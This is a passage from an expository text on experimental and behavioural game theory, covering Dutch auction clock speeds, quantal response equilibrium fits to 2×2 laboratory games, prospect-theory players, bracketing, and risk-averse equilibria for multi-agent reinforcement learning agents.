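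Neither the variance penalty nor Allais-type preferences alone can explain this pattern. A bidder who stops at a given price faces the same lottery however fast the clock runs, so a rule for ranking lotteries cannot explain an effect of clock speed. The variance penalty predicts the right direction for the fast clocks but the wrong one for the slow clock and the trading cards, while Allais-type preferences are right about the slow clock and the trading cards but wrong about the fast clocks.

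Nakajima suggests that people with Allais-type preferences may not have time to reconsider when the clock is fast, so they carry out their original plans. A fast Dutch auction would then resemble a sealed-bid one, but Katok and Kwasnica found that the fast Dutch auction brought in 9% less revenue than the sealed-bid auction.

Their explanation is that people enjoy the suspense of each step but dislike waiting. They estimate that the enjoyment is worth 0.27 tokens per step and that waiting costs 0.0143 tokens per second, or about $5.15 an hour. With these estimates, the two effects cancel at about 19 seconds per step, which fits the change of sign between 10 and 30 seconds. But they built the model to match results they already had, so the fit is not an independent test.

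Katok and Kwasnica also considered whether slow reactions explained the lower revenue in the 1-second auctions. People who stopped a fast clock later than they intended should have learned to stop sooner, but the revenue gap between the 1-second and sealed auctions did not shrink significantly in later rounds. The 10-second clock also brought in less than the sealed auction, even though it gave people plenty of time to react. Earlier work suggested that Dutch bidders fail to update their chances of winning correctly as the price falls. Katok and Kwasnica reply that this error should be about as common at every clock speed.

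Some of the difference may come from how the auctions look to bidders. In *Framing the first-price auction*, Turocy, Watson and Battalio made the screens for the two auctions as similar as they could and ran more rounds, but the difference persisted. They also tried a sealed auction with a clock, and its revenue was between that of the other two, according to *Framing effects on bidding behavior in experimental first-price sealed-bid money auctions*.

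EconPort, an online handbook of experimental economics, gives clock speed and impatience as the main explanation for the conflict between the laboratory and trading-card results. Katok and Kwasnica are more cautious because the two studies differed in many other ways. *Slow Dutch auctions* offers a more specific explanation for the trading-card results: bidders who wait have the trouble of coming back later. Nakajima doubts that this trouble was large enough to explain them, since the price fell only once a day and bidders could follow it through automatic e-mails.

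He proposes a test to separate the two explanations. If waiting costs cause the difference, it should become negligible relative to the price as the object becomes more valuable, because an hour of waiting costs the same whatever is for sale. If Allais-type preferences cause it, the difference should persist if people still have those preferences at higher stakes.

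## Laboratory games and the equilibria that describe them

Auction experiments test both a theory of bidding and a theory of risk. Games in which two players have two actions each are simpler, because a theory has to predict only how often Row and Column choose their first actions. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten little treasures of game theory and ten intuitive contradictions*, found that Nash equilibrium can describe behaviour in one-shot games well under one set of payoffs and badly under another. Variants of the penny game help to show why, because experimenters have run them many times for money with different prizes.

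### Ochs's games

In 1995 Jack Ochs published experiments with the following game, in which each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Ochs set X at 1, 4 or 9. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, always in the same role but against random opponents.

In the risk-neutral Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever X is, because only an even mixture keeps Column indifferent. Column plays Left with probability 1/(1 + X), which is 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 when X is 1, 4 or 9. A larger prize for Row should therefore change only Column's behaviour. However, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) report in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* that people in the role of Row played Top more often when X was larger.

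Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber later ran similar games with prizes in cents. In their game A, X was 90 and the other prizes were 10. In game D, X was 40. Averaged over sessions, the frequency of Top was 0.64 in game A and 0.55 in game D, and the frequency of Left was 0.23 in game A and 0.33 in game D. The figure for Top in game D is uncertain because it comes from only two sessions, with frequencies of 0.46 and 0.64.

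These games also test the median rule with real opponents. If both players maximised the lower median, they would mix evenly in both games, as in the penny game, because changing X from 40 to 90 does not change the order of the payoffs. The frequency of Left was well below one-half in all eight sessions, so the lower-median rule does not describe these players.

### Better actions more often

McKelvey and Palfrey had proposed quantal response equilibrium in 1995 for players who make mistakes. Such players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and each responds to the other's actual frequencies, mistakes included. In the usual "logit" version, if Top is worth T and Bottom is worth B, then

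probability of Top = e^(βT) / (e^(βT) + e^(βB)).

If β is 0, the player chooses at random. As β grows, the player chooses the better action almost every time.

With this kind of noise, Row's own prize affects how often Row plays Top. When X rises, Top becomes more attractive and Row plays it more often. Column then plays Left less often, but adjusts only gradually, so Top remains better than Bottom and Row still plays it more than half the time.

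The effect is too strong if players are risk-neutral. Goeree and colleagues estimated β at about 1.5 from Ochs's results. The fourth row below uses that value for games A and D, with payoffs in units of ten cents. For a group of games that includes A and D, they estimated a β of about 24 and a utility equal to the payoff in dollars raised to the power 0.57. The last row uses these estimates.

| | Game A: Top | Game A: Left | Game D: Top | Game D: Left |
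|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed** | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| **Nash, risk-neutral** | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **Nash, concave utility** | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| **Logit, risk-neutral** | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| **Logit, concave utility** | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Concave utility alone accounts for Column's frequencies but leaves Row's frequency at one-half, while noise alone moves Row's frequency too far. A model with both comes close to all four observations.

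### A safe action and a risky one

Goeree and colleagues designed another game to separate noise from risk aversion. Payoffs are in cents, and each player has a safe action (Top or Left) and a risky one.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Bottom** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In the risk-neutral Nash equilibrium, the probability of Top is 0.53 and the probability of Left is 0.47. Six groups of 10 to 12 people played ten rounds each, and the overall frequencies were 0.47 for Top and 0.65 for Left. Every group played Left more than half the time.

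Noise cannot explain this if players are risk-neutral. Suppose Column played Left more than half the time. Row would then earn more on average from Bottom than from Top, so Row would play Bottom more than half the time. But then Column would earn more on average from Right than from Left and would play Right more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. This holds for any noise that leaves players more likely to choose the better action.

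With utility equal to the payoff raised to the power 0.56, the Nash equilibrium moves to 0.37 for Top and 0.63 for Left. Adding logit noise brings Top back to 0.47 and puts Left at 0.65, which matches the data. This match is weak evidence, because Goeree and colleagues adjusted two parameters to fit two frequencies. Stronger evidence comes from their estimates of the exponent, which were almost the same for Ochs's games (0.58), this game (0.56) and the games that include A and D (0.57). The people who played the safe-and-risky game also made ten choices between lotteries with the same prizes, and those choices gave an exponent of 0.69.

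The estimate for Ochs's games does not fit this explanation easily, though. Ochs paid people in tickets for a cash prize, so that their chance of winning was proportional to their points. An expected utility maximiser would then be risk-neutral in points, however concave their utility of money. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the tickets failed to make people risk-neutral. Alternatively, the exponent may capture something other than the utility of money, such as a tendency to give too little attention to large prizes.

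### Twelve games in Bonn

The largest of these experiments is in Selten and Chmura's *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (2008). At the University of Bonn, 864 students each played one of twelve games for 200 rounds, in groups of four Row players and four Column players with changing opponents. In the first game, Top pays Row one point more than Bottom if Column plays Left and ten points less if Column plays Right, so a risk-neutral Row is indifferent when Column plays Left with probability 10/11.

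The twelve games form six pairs. In one game of each pair, the two players' payoffs always add up to a constant. To make the other game, Selten and Chmura added a constant to Row's payoffs in the Right column and to Column's payoffs in the Top row, which doesn't change a risk-neutral player's best replies. The table gives the frequency of Top, then the frequency of Left.

| Pair | Nash prediction | Observed, constant-sum game | Observed, other game |
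|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.08, 0.69 | 0.14, 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.18, 0.73 | 0.22, 0.53 | 0.25, 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.27, 0.91 | 0.20, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.36, 0.82 | 0.29, 0.74 | 0.37, 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.36, 0.73 | 0.33, 0.66 | 0.33, 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.45, 0.64 | 0.45, 0.60 | 0.44, 0.60 |

Nash equilibrium predictions were off by an average of 4 percentage points for Row and 13 for Column, who played Left less often than predicted in all twelve games. They were still more accurate than assuming that both players chose each action with equal probability, which would have been off by 22 points for Row and 16 for Column.

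Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium with quantal response equilibrium and three other theories. In action-sampling equilibrium, a player remembers seven of the opponents' past actions and chooses the best reply to that sample. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player compares six past payoffs from each action. In impulse balance equilibrium, a player who would have earned more from the other action feels an impulse towards it in proportion to the missed payoff. Losses count double. The frequencies of the actions settle where the average impulses in the two directions are equal.

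Of five theories, Selten and Chmura originally ranked impulse balance first, quantal response fourth and Nash last. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, found errors in the calculations. After correcting them, they concluded that Nash fitted clearly worst and that the other four did about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) replied in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepting the corrections but maintaining that both sampling theories still fitted significantly better than quantal response over all the games.

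That comparison used risk-neutral quantal response. In *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) found that quantal response equilibria with risk aversion added can reproduce average play in the twelve Bonn games and the safe-and-risky game to within 1%.

Selten and colleagues also object more generally to theories with adjustable parameters. Estimates of β ranged from 0 to 3.62 across the data sets in the dispute, so nobody could have used a theory that depends on β to predict behaviour in a new game before seeing it played. Nash equilibrium and impulse balance equilibrium can make such predictions because they have no parameters to fit.

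### Players who overweight small chances

Prospect theory is the best-known alternative to expected utility as a description of individual choice, which makes it a natural candidate for describing play in games. A prospect theory player measures payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point. With the usual parameters, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25x^0.88. The player also distorts probabilities, so that a 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5% and a 90% chance as about 71%.

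In the modern version of the theory, the player applies this distortion to the probability of getting at least a given payoff, so the player never chooses a dominated lottery. But a mixture of two lotteries can then be worth more than both of them or less than both. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (Phade and Anantharam, 2020) gives an example of each.

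- Alice values a 34% chance of $20,000 at 969 and a 17% chance of $30,000 at 932. If she takes the first with probability 16/17 and the second with probability 1/17, she has a 1% chance of $30,000 and a 32% chance of $20,000. She values this at 1,023, because she overweights the 1% chance.
- Charlie values two other lotteries at exactly 2 each, but values an even mixture of them at 1.985.

Phade and Anantharam prove that a prospect theory player always ranks a mixture of lotteries between the lotteries it combines only if the player maximises expected utility. A player like Charlie can remove a Nash equilibrium for the same reason a variance-penalising player does.

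Waldner and colleagues report from Leclerc's dissertation that prospect theory players have no Nash equilibrium in, for example, Ochs's game with X = 4. They have an equilibrium in beliefs, in which Top has probability about 0.5 and Left about 0.05. If X = 1, the ordinary Nash equilibrium remains, and both players mix evenly, as in the penny game with equal prizes.

For X = 4, prospect theory's prediction is further from the data than the risk-neutral one. If players are risk-neutral, Column should play Left with probability 0.20, and Column players chose it with frequency 0.33 in game D, which has the same ratio of prizes. Prospect theory's exact prediction depends on the reference point. If players use the parameters above, count every payoff as a gain and evaluate each action separately, Row is indifferent when Column plays Left with probability 0.12. The corresponding prediction for game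 A is 0.04, and the observed frequency was 0.23. These predictions are too low because Row, in prospect theory, overweights the small chance of the large prize, so Column has to play Left very rarely to keep Row indifferent.

Goeree and colleagues found the same problem when they replaced concave utility with a distortion of probabilities. The new model fit Ochs's data almost as well, but the best-fitting distortion underweighted small probabilities, the opposite of what prospect theory assumes.

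### Two readings of a mixed strategy

Under expected utility, the equilibria are the same whether a mixed strategy describes Row's random device or Column's uncertainty about Row's action. Phade and Anantharam show that the two interpretations can give different equilibria when players follow prospect theory.

They call a random device that a player commits to in advance a "black box". Alice needs one to get her mixture. If she tossed a coin herself and it selected the second lottery, she would switch to the first, which she prefers.

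In one of their examples, Column is risk-neutral and Row distorts probabilities, though by a different formula from the one above.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Column plays Right with probability below 0.340, Row's best black box plays Top for certain. Above 0.340, it plays Bottom at least 99.6% of the time. Just above 0.340, it leaves a small chance of Top because Row overweights a tiny chance of winning 4. Column is willing to mix only if Row plays Bottom with probability one-half, and none of Row's best black boxes does so. The table shows the result for each combination of what Row chooses and what Column knows.

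| Row chooses | Column knows Row's choice? | Equilibrium in this game | Does every finite game have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | Yes | None | No |
| A single action | No | Bottom 0.5, Right 0.38 | Yes |
| A black box | Yes | None | No |
| A black box | No | Bottom 0.5, Right 0.34 | Yes |

In the last row, Column thinks Row's box is about equally likely to always play Top or to nearly always play Bottom. With a fixed reference point, this is the same condition as Leclerc's equilibrium in beliefs. A risk-neutral Row would be indifferent if Right had probability 0.5.

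The second and fourth rows would give the same answer for the variance-penalising Row in the penny game, because that player's best black box never randomises. Before deriving a prediction for players like Alice, an experimenter would have to know whether people can commit to a random device.

### Treating separate games separately

In *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (revised July 2026), Sandomirskiy, Sung, Tamuz and Wincelberg impose three conditions on a theory that predicts play in every finite game. They do not assume any rule for ranking lotteries.

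- Monotonicity: if one action's payoffs stochastically dominate another's, given how the others play, the player does not choose the dominated action more often.
- Bracketing: if people play two unrelated games at once and add up the payoffs, one possible prediction is that they play each game as they would alone, with independent choices.
- Anonymity: the theory treats all players alike.

Bracketing also allows other predictions for the combined game. There is some evidence that people bracket. In an experiment by James Bland, most people treated two combined games separately, even when doing so cost them money.

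Suppose first that monotonicity applies to averages, so that a player never chooses an action with a lower average payoff more often than one with a higher average. Then the only theories that remain are those that predict only Nash equilibria and those that predict only logit equilibria with the same β in all games.

Suppose a player offered a choice between 1 and 0 always takes the 1, but in some other game sometimes plays an action worth 0.25 less than the best one. When five copies of that game are combined with the choice between 1 and 0, playing the best action five times and taking the 0 is worth 0.25 more than playing the worse action five times and taking the 1. But the player follows the second plan with positive probability and never follows the first, which violates monotonicity. So a player who never takes the 0 must always play best replies.

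The player might instead take the 1 three times as often as the 0. If this player makes two choices between 1 and 0 and then one between 2 and 0, taking 1, 1, 0 gives the same total as taking 0, 0, 2. The conditions imply that such a player makes equally good choices equally often, so the odds of taking the 2 over the 0 must be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1. This is the logit formula, in which odds multiply when payoffs add.

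The result gives a reason to prefer the logit formula to other forms of noise, but it requires a single β for all games. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested that requirement in their experiments and rejected it.

If monotonicity applies only to stochastic dominance, more theories qualify. In every game, players then respond to the same statistic, a single number that summarises an action's payoffs. The statistic must never give a dominated lottery a higher value, and its value for the sum of two independent lotteries must equal the sum of their separate values. Every such statistic is a weighted average of the certain amounts that exponential-utility players with different coefficients would accept in place of the lottery. The coefficients may be positive, negative, zero or infinite, so the mean, the worst payoff and the best payoff are included.

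The resulting predictions are called statistic response equilibria. In the Nash version, players use only the actions with the highest value, while in the logit version they use better actions more often. The logit version has an equilibrium in every game, but the Nash version does so exactly when the statistic gives no weight to the worst or best payoff. In both versions, players evaluate each action separately, so the uncertainty from their own mixing does not affect their evaluations.

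Sandomirskiy and colleagues narrow the family by requiring that every action have some chance of being played, and that if it is a solution for everyone to mix evenly, it remain one when all payoffs shrink in proportion. This leaves only logit players who respond to a weighted combination of an action's worst, average and best payoffs. Such players can make the Allais choices. For example, with a weight of 1/3 on the worst payoff and 2/3 on the average, the certain million is worth 1 million and the riskier option 0.93 million. In the second choice, the safer option is worth 0.07 million and the riskier one 0.33 million. But these players cannot violate expected utility when all the options have the same best and worst payoffs.

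### Which rules qualify

The variance penalty and the median each meet one of the two requirements for a statistic.

| Rule | Do values add across independent lotteries? | Does it respect dominance? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Yes |
| Worst, average and best payoff | Yes | Yes |
| Variance penalty | Yes | No |
| Median | No | Yes |
| Square-root utility | No | Yes |

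A variance-penalising player can evaluate separate games one at a time, because means and variances both add across independent lotteries. But this player may choose a dominated action if the payoffs are large enough.

A median-maximiser avoids that mistake but can't always treat games separately. If two games each offer a choice between a sure 0.1 and a 40% chance of 1, the player takes the 0.1 when considering either game alone, but prefers both gambles to a sure 0.2 when considering the games together.

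Square-root utility fails less obviously. A toss between 0 and 4 is worth the same as a sure 1, but two independent tosses are worth 2.91 rather than 2. This matters because a utility function close to the square root fitted the laboratory games well. To compare it with the rules that do add up, we can suppose that Row was indifferent at the frequencies with which Column actually played Left, and work out what each rule would need to assume.

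| Game | Largest prize in cents | Exponent on money | Exponential coefficient per cent | λ per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 40 | 0.53 | 0.056 | 0.019 |
| A | 90 | 0.56 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Safe and risky | 370 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The exponent hardly changes as the prizes grow, while the other two parameters fall by a factor of about ten or more. This calculation ignores noise and compares different groups of people, so it gives only rough evidence that no single variance penalty or exponential utility will describe people at both small and large stakes. A weighted average of several exponential players might do better, but it would need more parameters.

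The combination of worst, average and best payoffs fits play in game A poorly. Column's two actions have the same best and worst payoffs, so only the average payoff can explain why Column preferred Right, and it needs a large weight. With that weight, Row should have played Top more than 99% of the time, but Row played it 64% of the time. Any weight on the best payoff would make Top even more attractive.

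### Describing players and advising them

A theory may describe people well because it reproduces their mistakes. In game A, Top earned an average of 20.4 cents a round against Column's actual frequencies and Bottom earned 7.7, so a risk-neutral Row player would have played Top every time. The Row players mixed instead and earned about 15.9 cents a round, 4.5 cents less than they could have earned.

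With an exponent of 0.57, the two actions are almost equally good, so the same behaviour could reflect a dislike of risk. But that dislike is hard to defend as a reason over many rounds. The Bonn students earned about €24 for 200 rounds, including €5 for attending, so playing earned them less than 10 cents a round. By Thoma's argument about small, repeated risks, someone who considers all 200 rounds together should care almost entirely about each round's average payoff.

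The adviser's recommendation also depends on who else receives it. If every Row in game A played Top, the Columns would learn to play Right, and Top would earn the Rows nothing. A Nash equilibrium is advice that remains good when everyone knows and follows it, even if nobody follows it now. Quantal response equilibrium lacks this property, because a player who learns the frequencies can usually gain by making fewer mistakes.

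Someone who designs a program to play against people needs one theory to describe how people play and another to choose the program's moves. If the description is wrong, the program can choose badly. For example, if a risk-neutral program in the role of Row in game D predicted that people would play Left 12% of the time, it would calculate an expected payoff of 4.8 cents for Top and 8.8 cents for Bottom, and would choose Bottom. Against the people who actually played, Top earned 13 cents and Bottom less than 7.

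## Learning agents that are averse only to others' randomness

The designer of a game-playing program can choose its attitude to risk. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error while their actions affect each other's rewards, and researchers often want the programs to be cautious about what the others might do. But if the programs penalize all uncertainty, including that from their own random choices, they may have no equilibrium to learn. Researchers therefore usually have them penalize only the randomness from other players or the environment. They can leave out a player's own randomness in two ways, which may lead to different equilibria.

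### Moving first or second

Dekel and colleagues showed in 1991 that whether an equilibrium exists can depend on the order in which players picture the random draws. Suppose Row and Column both draw their actions at random. If Row pictures moving first, Row imagines drawing Top or Bottom and then facing the lottery created by Column's draw. If Row pictures moving second, Row imagines Column's draw and then the lottery created by Row's own draw. Either way, Row works backwards, replacing each second-stage lottery with the certain sum that Row values equally. The order would make no difference if Row instead multiplied the probabilities of the two draws.

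If each player pictures moving first, every finite game has an equilibrium. The proof assumes only continuity, respect for dominance, and that improving one of the second-stage lotteries improves the whole compound lottery. If Top and Bottom are both best replies for Row, Row values them at the same certain sum. A random draw between two equal sums yields that sum, so every mixture of Top and Bottom is also a best reply. The set of best replies is therefore convex, as Nash's proof requires.

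When players picture moving second, their best replies are convex in every game only if they maximise expected utility. Nash's proof relies on convex best replies, so it does not show that other players have an equilibrium in every game. Dekel and colleagues did not know whether the existence of an equilibrium in every game also requires expected utility, but they gave an example with no equilibrium. The following payoffs, with Row's listed first, produce the best replies in that example.

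| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Column is risk-neutral. Row values a lottery at the average of its worse half, so an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth 0.

Suppose Column plays Right with probability 2/3. Top then gives Row 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. The worse half of this lottery is two-thirds 0s and one-third 3s, so Top is worth 1. Bottom is also worth 1, because its worse half consists entirely of 1s. If Row imagines moving first, Row therefore values a fair coin toss between Top and Bottom at 1. The toss makes Column indifferent between Left and Right, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

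A Row who imagines moving second values the same toss at 1/3. Against Left the toss gives 0 or 2, which is worth 0, and against Right it gives 3 or 1, which is worth 1. Row therefore faces a 1/3 chance of 0 and a 2/3 chance of 1, and the worse half of that distribution averages 1/3. Whatever Column does, this Row's best reply is either Top for certain or Bottom with probability at least 3/4. Column will mix only if Row mixes evenly, which this Row never does, so in any equilibrium Column would have to play one action for certain. But Row then has a single best reply, and it makes Column want to switch, so no equilibrium exists.

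When Row imagines moving first, every action Row might draw is worth the same certain sum, so Row also has no reason to ignore the result and draw again.

### Three ways to value a mixture in the penny game

In the penny game with λ = 1/4, three ways of applying the variance penalty each give a different answer. The names of the last two come from Mazumdar and colleagues, who use them for a wider class of rules.

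- Single-lottery: Row multiplies all the probabilities and applies the penalty to the resulting lottery.
- Action-dependent: Row values Top and Bottom separately, each with its penalty, and then averages the two values using the probabilities of the mixture.
- Aggregate: Row averages over the mixture separately for each of Column's actions, and applies the penalty only to the difference between those averages.

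With the single-lottery evaluation, the game has no Nash equilibrium, as we saw earlier.

With the action-dependent evaluation, the value of a mixture is linear in Row's own probabilities, so Row is willing to mix whenever Top and Bottom are equally good. We found earlier that they are equally good when Column plays Left with probability 0.393, and that Column is indifferent when Row plays Top with probability 0.283. These are the same probabilities as in the equilibrium in beliefs, but here they form a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is the same if players imagine moving first, because applying a second penalty to a draw between two equal sums changes nothing.

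With the aggregate evaluation, let Row play Top with probability p and Column play Left with probability q. Row then receives 2p on average against Left and 1 − p against Right. The two averages differ by 3p − 1, so their variance is q(1 − q)(3p − 1)², and the mixture is worth

2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − q(1 − q)(3p − 1)²/4.

If Row mixes, the slope of this expression in p must be zero, which gives

3q − 1 = 1.5q(1 − q)(3p − 1).

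The same calculation for Column gives

3p − 1 = −1.5p(1 − p)(3q − 1).

The first equation implies that 3p − 1 and 3q − 1 have the same sign, and the second implies that they have opposite signs, so both must be zero and p = q = 1/3. No equilibrium contains a pure strategy, because if one player used one, the other would have a single best reply, and the first player would then switch.

This is also the risk-neutral equilibrium, and it is the same for every λ. Row plays Top a third of the time and so averages 2/3 against either of Column's actions, which makes the penalty zero.

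The table shows how Row values a fair coin toss between Top and Bottom when Column plays Left with probability 0.393.

| Evaluation | Variance that Row counts | Value of the toss | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lottery | 0.604 | 0.545 | None |
| Action-dependent | 0.596 | 0.547 | Top 0.283, Left 0.393 |
| Aggregate | 0.060 | 0.682 | Top 0.333, Left 0.333 |

The action-dependent evaluation leaves out only the variance due to the difference between the average payoffs of Top and Bottom, which is about 1% of the total. The aggregate evaluation leaves out 90% of the total because it replaces the toss with half of Top's payoff plus half of Bottom's. The variation in these two halves partly cancels, since Top yields a payoff when Column plays Left and Bottom yields one when Column plays Right.

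The two evaluations also disagree in games that are not zero-sum. In McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's game D, where the largest prize is 40 cents and the others are 10, people played Top with frequency 0.55 and Left with frequency 0.33. If λ is 0.19 per ten cents, the equilibrium frequencies are 0.50 and 0.33 under the action-dependent evaluation, and 0.53 and 0.34 under the aggregate one. The aggregate evaluation predicts the observed shift toward Top without assuming that players make mistakes, because Column hedges by playing Left more often and Row must play Top more often to offset this. But the predicted shift is too small when the largest prize is 90 cents. With λ reduced to 0.09 to match the frequency of Left, the predicted frequency of Top is 0.52, while the observed frequency was 0.64.

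### An imaginary adversary

Mazumdar and colleagues let players use any convex risk measure instead of the variance penalty. Such a measure assigns each random payoff a number for its risk, which the player wants to keep low, and has three properties.

- Monotonicity: a payoff that is never lower than another has no more risk.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain amount m to a payoff lowers its risk by exactly m.
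- Convexity: a share of one payoff combined with the remaining share of another has no more risk than the weighted average of their risks.

Convexity here refers to splitting a stake between two payoffs, not to choosing one of them by coin toss. The variance penalty is not a convex risk measure, because it can rank one lottery below another even when the first always pays at least as much. For a player with exponential utility, the negative of a lottery's certainty equivalent (the smallest certain sum the player would accept in its place) is a convex risk measure.

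Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied proved in 2002 that every such measure has a dual form. If Column's strategy is π, Row's risk from a payoff X is the largest value, over all probabilities p for Column's actions, of

(average of −X under p) − D(p, π).

We can read this as a contest with an imaginary adversary, who replaces Column's strategy π with p to hurt Row but incurs a penalty D for moving away from π. For exponential utility with coefficient τ, D is 1/τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger τ lowers the penalty for any given move, which makes Row more cautious.

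For example, suppose that τ = 1/2 in the penny game and Column plays Left with probability 0.384. If Row plays Top, the adversary lowers the probability of Left to 0.186, which reduces Row's average payoff from 0.767 to 0.373. The adversary's penalty for this change is 0.183. Row therefore values Top at 0.373 + 0.183 = 0.556, the same as the certain sum found earlier with the exponential formula.

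In the aggregate version, the adversary must choose a single p for the whole mixture before Row draws an action. In the action-dependent version, the adversary may choose a different p for each of Row's actions, as if it already knew the draw. Mazumdar and colleagues find the aggregate version easier to analyse but say it leads to more conservative play.

Both versions always have an equilibrium. When the others' strategies are fixed, a player's risk is convex in the player's own probabilities in the aggregate version and linear in them in the action-dependent version, so a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Mazumdar and colleagues stress that this result depends on leaving out the players' own randomness, since Fiat and Papadimitriou had shown that an equilibrium may not exist when it is included.

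### Adding mistakes to make the equilibrium easy to find

An equilibrium can exist and still be hard to compute, even when players are risk-neutral. Mazumdar and colleagues therefore assume that players make mistakes, as in quantal response equilibrium. Each player minimises risk plus ε times a function that penalises strategies close to a pure action. This function can be the negative entropy, which gives risk-neutral players the logit formula with β = 1/ε, or the log-barrier, which grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero.

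A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can lower this total by changing only their own strategy. Players can differ in their aversion to risk, τ, and their level of noise, ε.

With two players and the aggregate version, Mazumdar and colleagues show that simple learning methods find such an equilibrium if

ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1.

This holds for two standard pairings of a risk measure with a noise function, one of which combines exponential utility with the log-barrier. The methods are "no-regret", meaning that a player's average result eventually becomes about as good as the best fixed strategy would have given. In most games they guarantee only a correlated pattern of play, but under the condition, each player's average strategy over time is part of an equilibrium.

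The payoffs do not appear in the condition. The proof turns the two-player game into a four-player game in which each player faces their own adversary. Each adversary loses what their player gains from the payoff table, so the payoffs cancel when we add up all four players' costs. Only the noise functions remain, and the condition ensures there is enough noise for the argument to work.

The condition still rules out players who are only slightly risk-averse and make few mistakes. If both players have ε = 0.1, they need τ of at least 10. With exponential utility, a player with τ = 10 values an even chance of 2 or nothing at 0.07, although its average is 1. The guarantee therefore covers players who are very risk-averse or make many mistakes, but not those close to the players of ordinary Nash equilibrium.

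### What the fit to thirteen games shows

Mazumdar and colleagues' equilibrium can reproduce average play in the twelve Bonn games and the safe-and-risky game to within 1%. The parameter values that do this also satisfy the condition for easy computation.

The close fit is weak evidence that people play this way. When each player has two actions, average play consists of two numbers, the frequencies of Top and Left. The model has four parameters, and Mazumdar and colleagues chose their values separately for each game. They also tried two pairings of risk measure and noise. Their algorithm's results varied by about 2% between runs, so we can learn little about the model itself from a 1% match.

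The exercise does show that the condition is consistent with the frequencies seen in these experiments. A stronger test would be to estimate the four parameters from some of the games and use them to predict the frequencies in the others. Goeree and colleagues' exponent on money passed a test of this kind when its estimates were almost the same in three sets of games.

### Penalising variance between drivers

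Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022) had already used the aggregate evaluation with a variance penalty in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*. They subtract γ times the variance across the other players' actions and require every player to give each action at least a small probability, so that no player can ignore a rare mistake. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

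Their main example has two drivers on the same road, each stuck behind a tractor. If neither driver overtakes, each gets 5. If only one does, that driver gets 20 and the other gets nothing. If both do, each loses 50.

Suppose the other driver overtakes with probability 0.01. Switching from nearly always staying in lane to nearly always overtaking raises a driver's average payoff from about 5 to 19 and its variance from 0.32 to 47.6. Slumbers and colleagues conclude that a driver with γ above 0.32 should stay in lane.

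That conclusion does not account for mixed strategies. If γ is 1/2, the driver's best reply under their rule is to overtake with probability 0.27. The rule gives this strategy a variance of 4.9 because it treats the driver as performing about a quarter of an overtaking manoeuvre, but the driver's actual payoff has a variance of 53. If every action must have a probability of at least 0.01, the best reply under the rule is to overtake as rarely as possible only when γ is about 2 or more.

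The rule can still make the road safer in equilibrium. When both drivers are risk-neutral and use the same strategy, each overtakes with probability 0.23, and both overtake at once 5.3% of the time. With γ = 1/2 and the same minimum probability, the game has an equilibrium in which each overtakes with probability 0.03, so both overtake at once only 0.09% of the time.

Slumbers and colleagues also trained neural networks in a simulated version of this road. Their method builds up a collection of policies. It treats each policy as an action in a payoff table, finds an equilibrium of that table, and trains a new policy against that equilibrium. In 50 test drives, the risk-averse cars crashed 5.5 times on average. Cars trained by five other methods, including one based on Nash equilibrium, crashed between 38 and 43 times.

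Risk aversion may not account for the whole difference, because the other cars may have learned poor strategies. Their methods ignore variance and should be better at raising the average reward, but the risk-averse cars also earned a higher average, 4.4 compared with 1.6 for the best of the others.

The results were less clear in a hunting game, where two agents can catch a stag together for a large reward or gather plants safely. The risk-averse agents gathered plants and almost never caught the stag, but the stag gored them 5.7 times on average, compared with 4.4 times for agents trained towards Nash equilibrium. Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge that their rule penalises good surprises as well as bad ones, and that their methods may not converge in every game.

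### Games that continue for many steps

Cars and robots face a new situation after every move. A Markov game describes this as a series of payoff tables, where the players' actions affect both their immediate rewards and which table comes next. If the game has a fixed number of steps, Mazumdar and colleagues can solve it by working backwards from the last step. Without a fixed end, the players usually discount the future by multiplying rewards by another factor below 1 for each later step.

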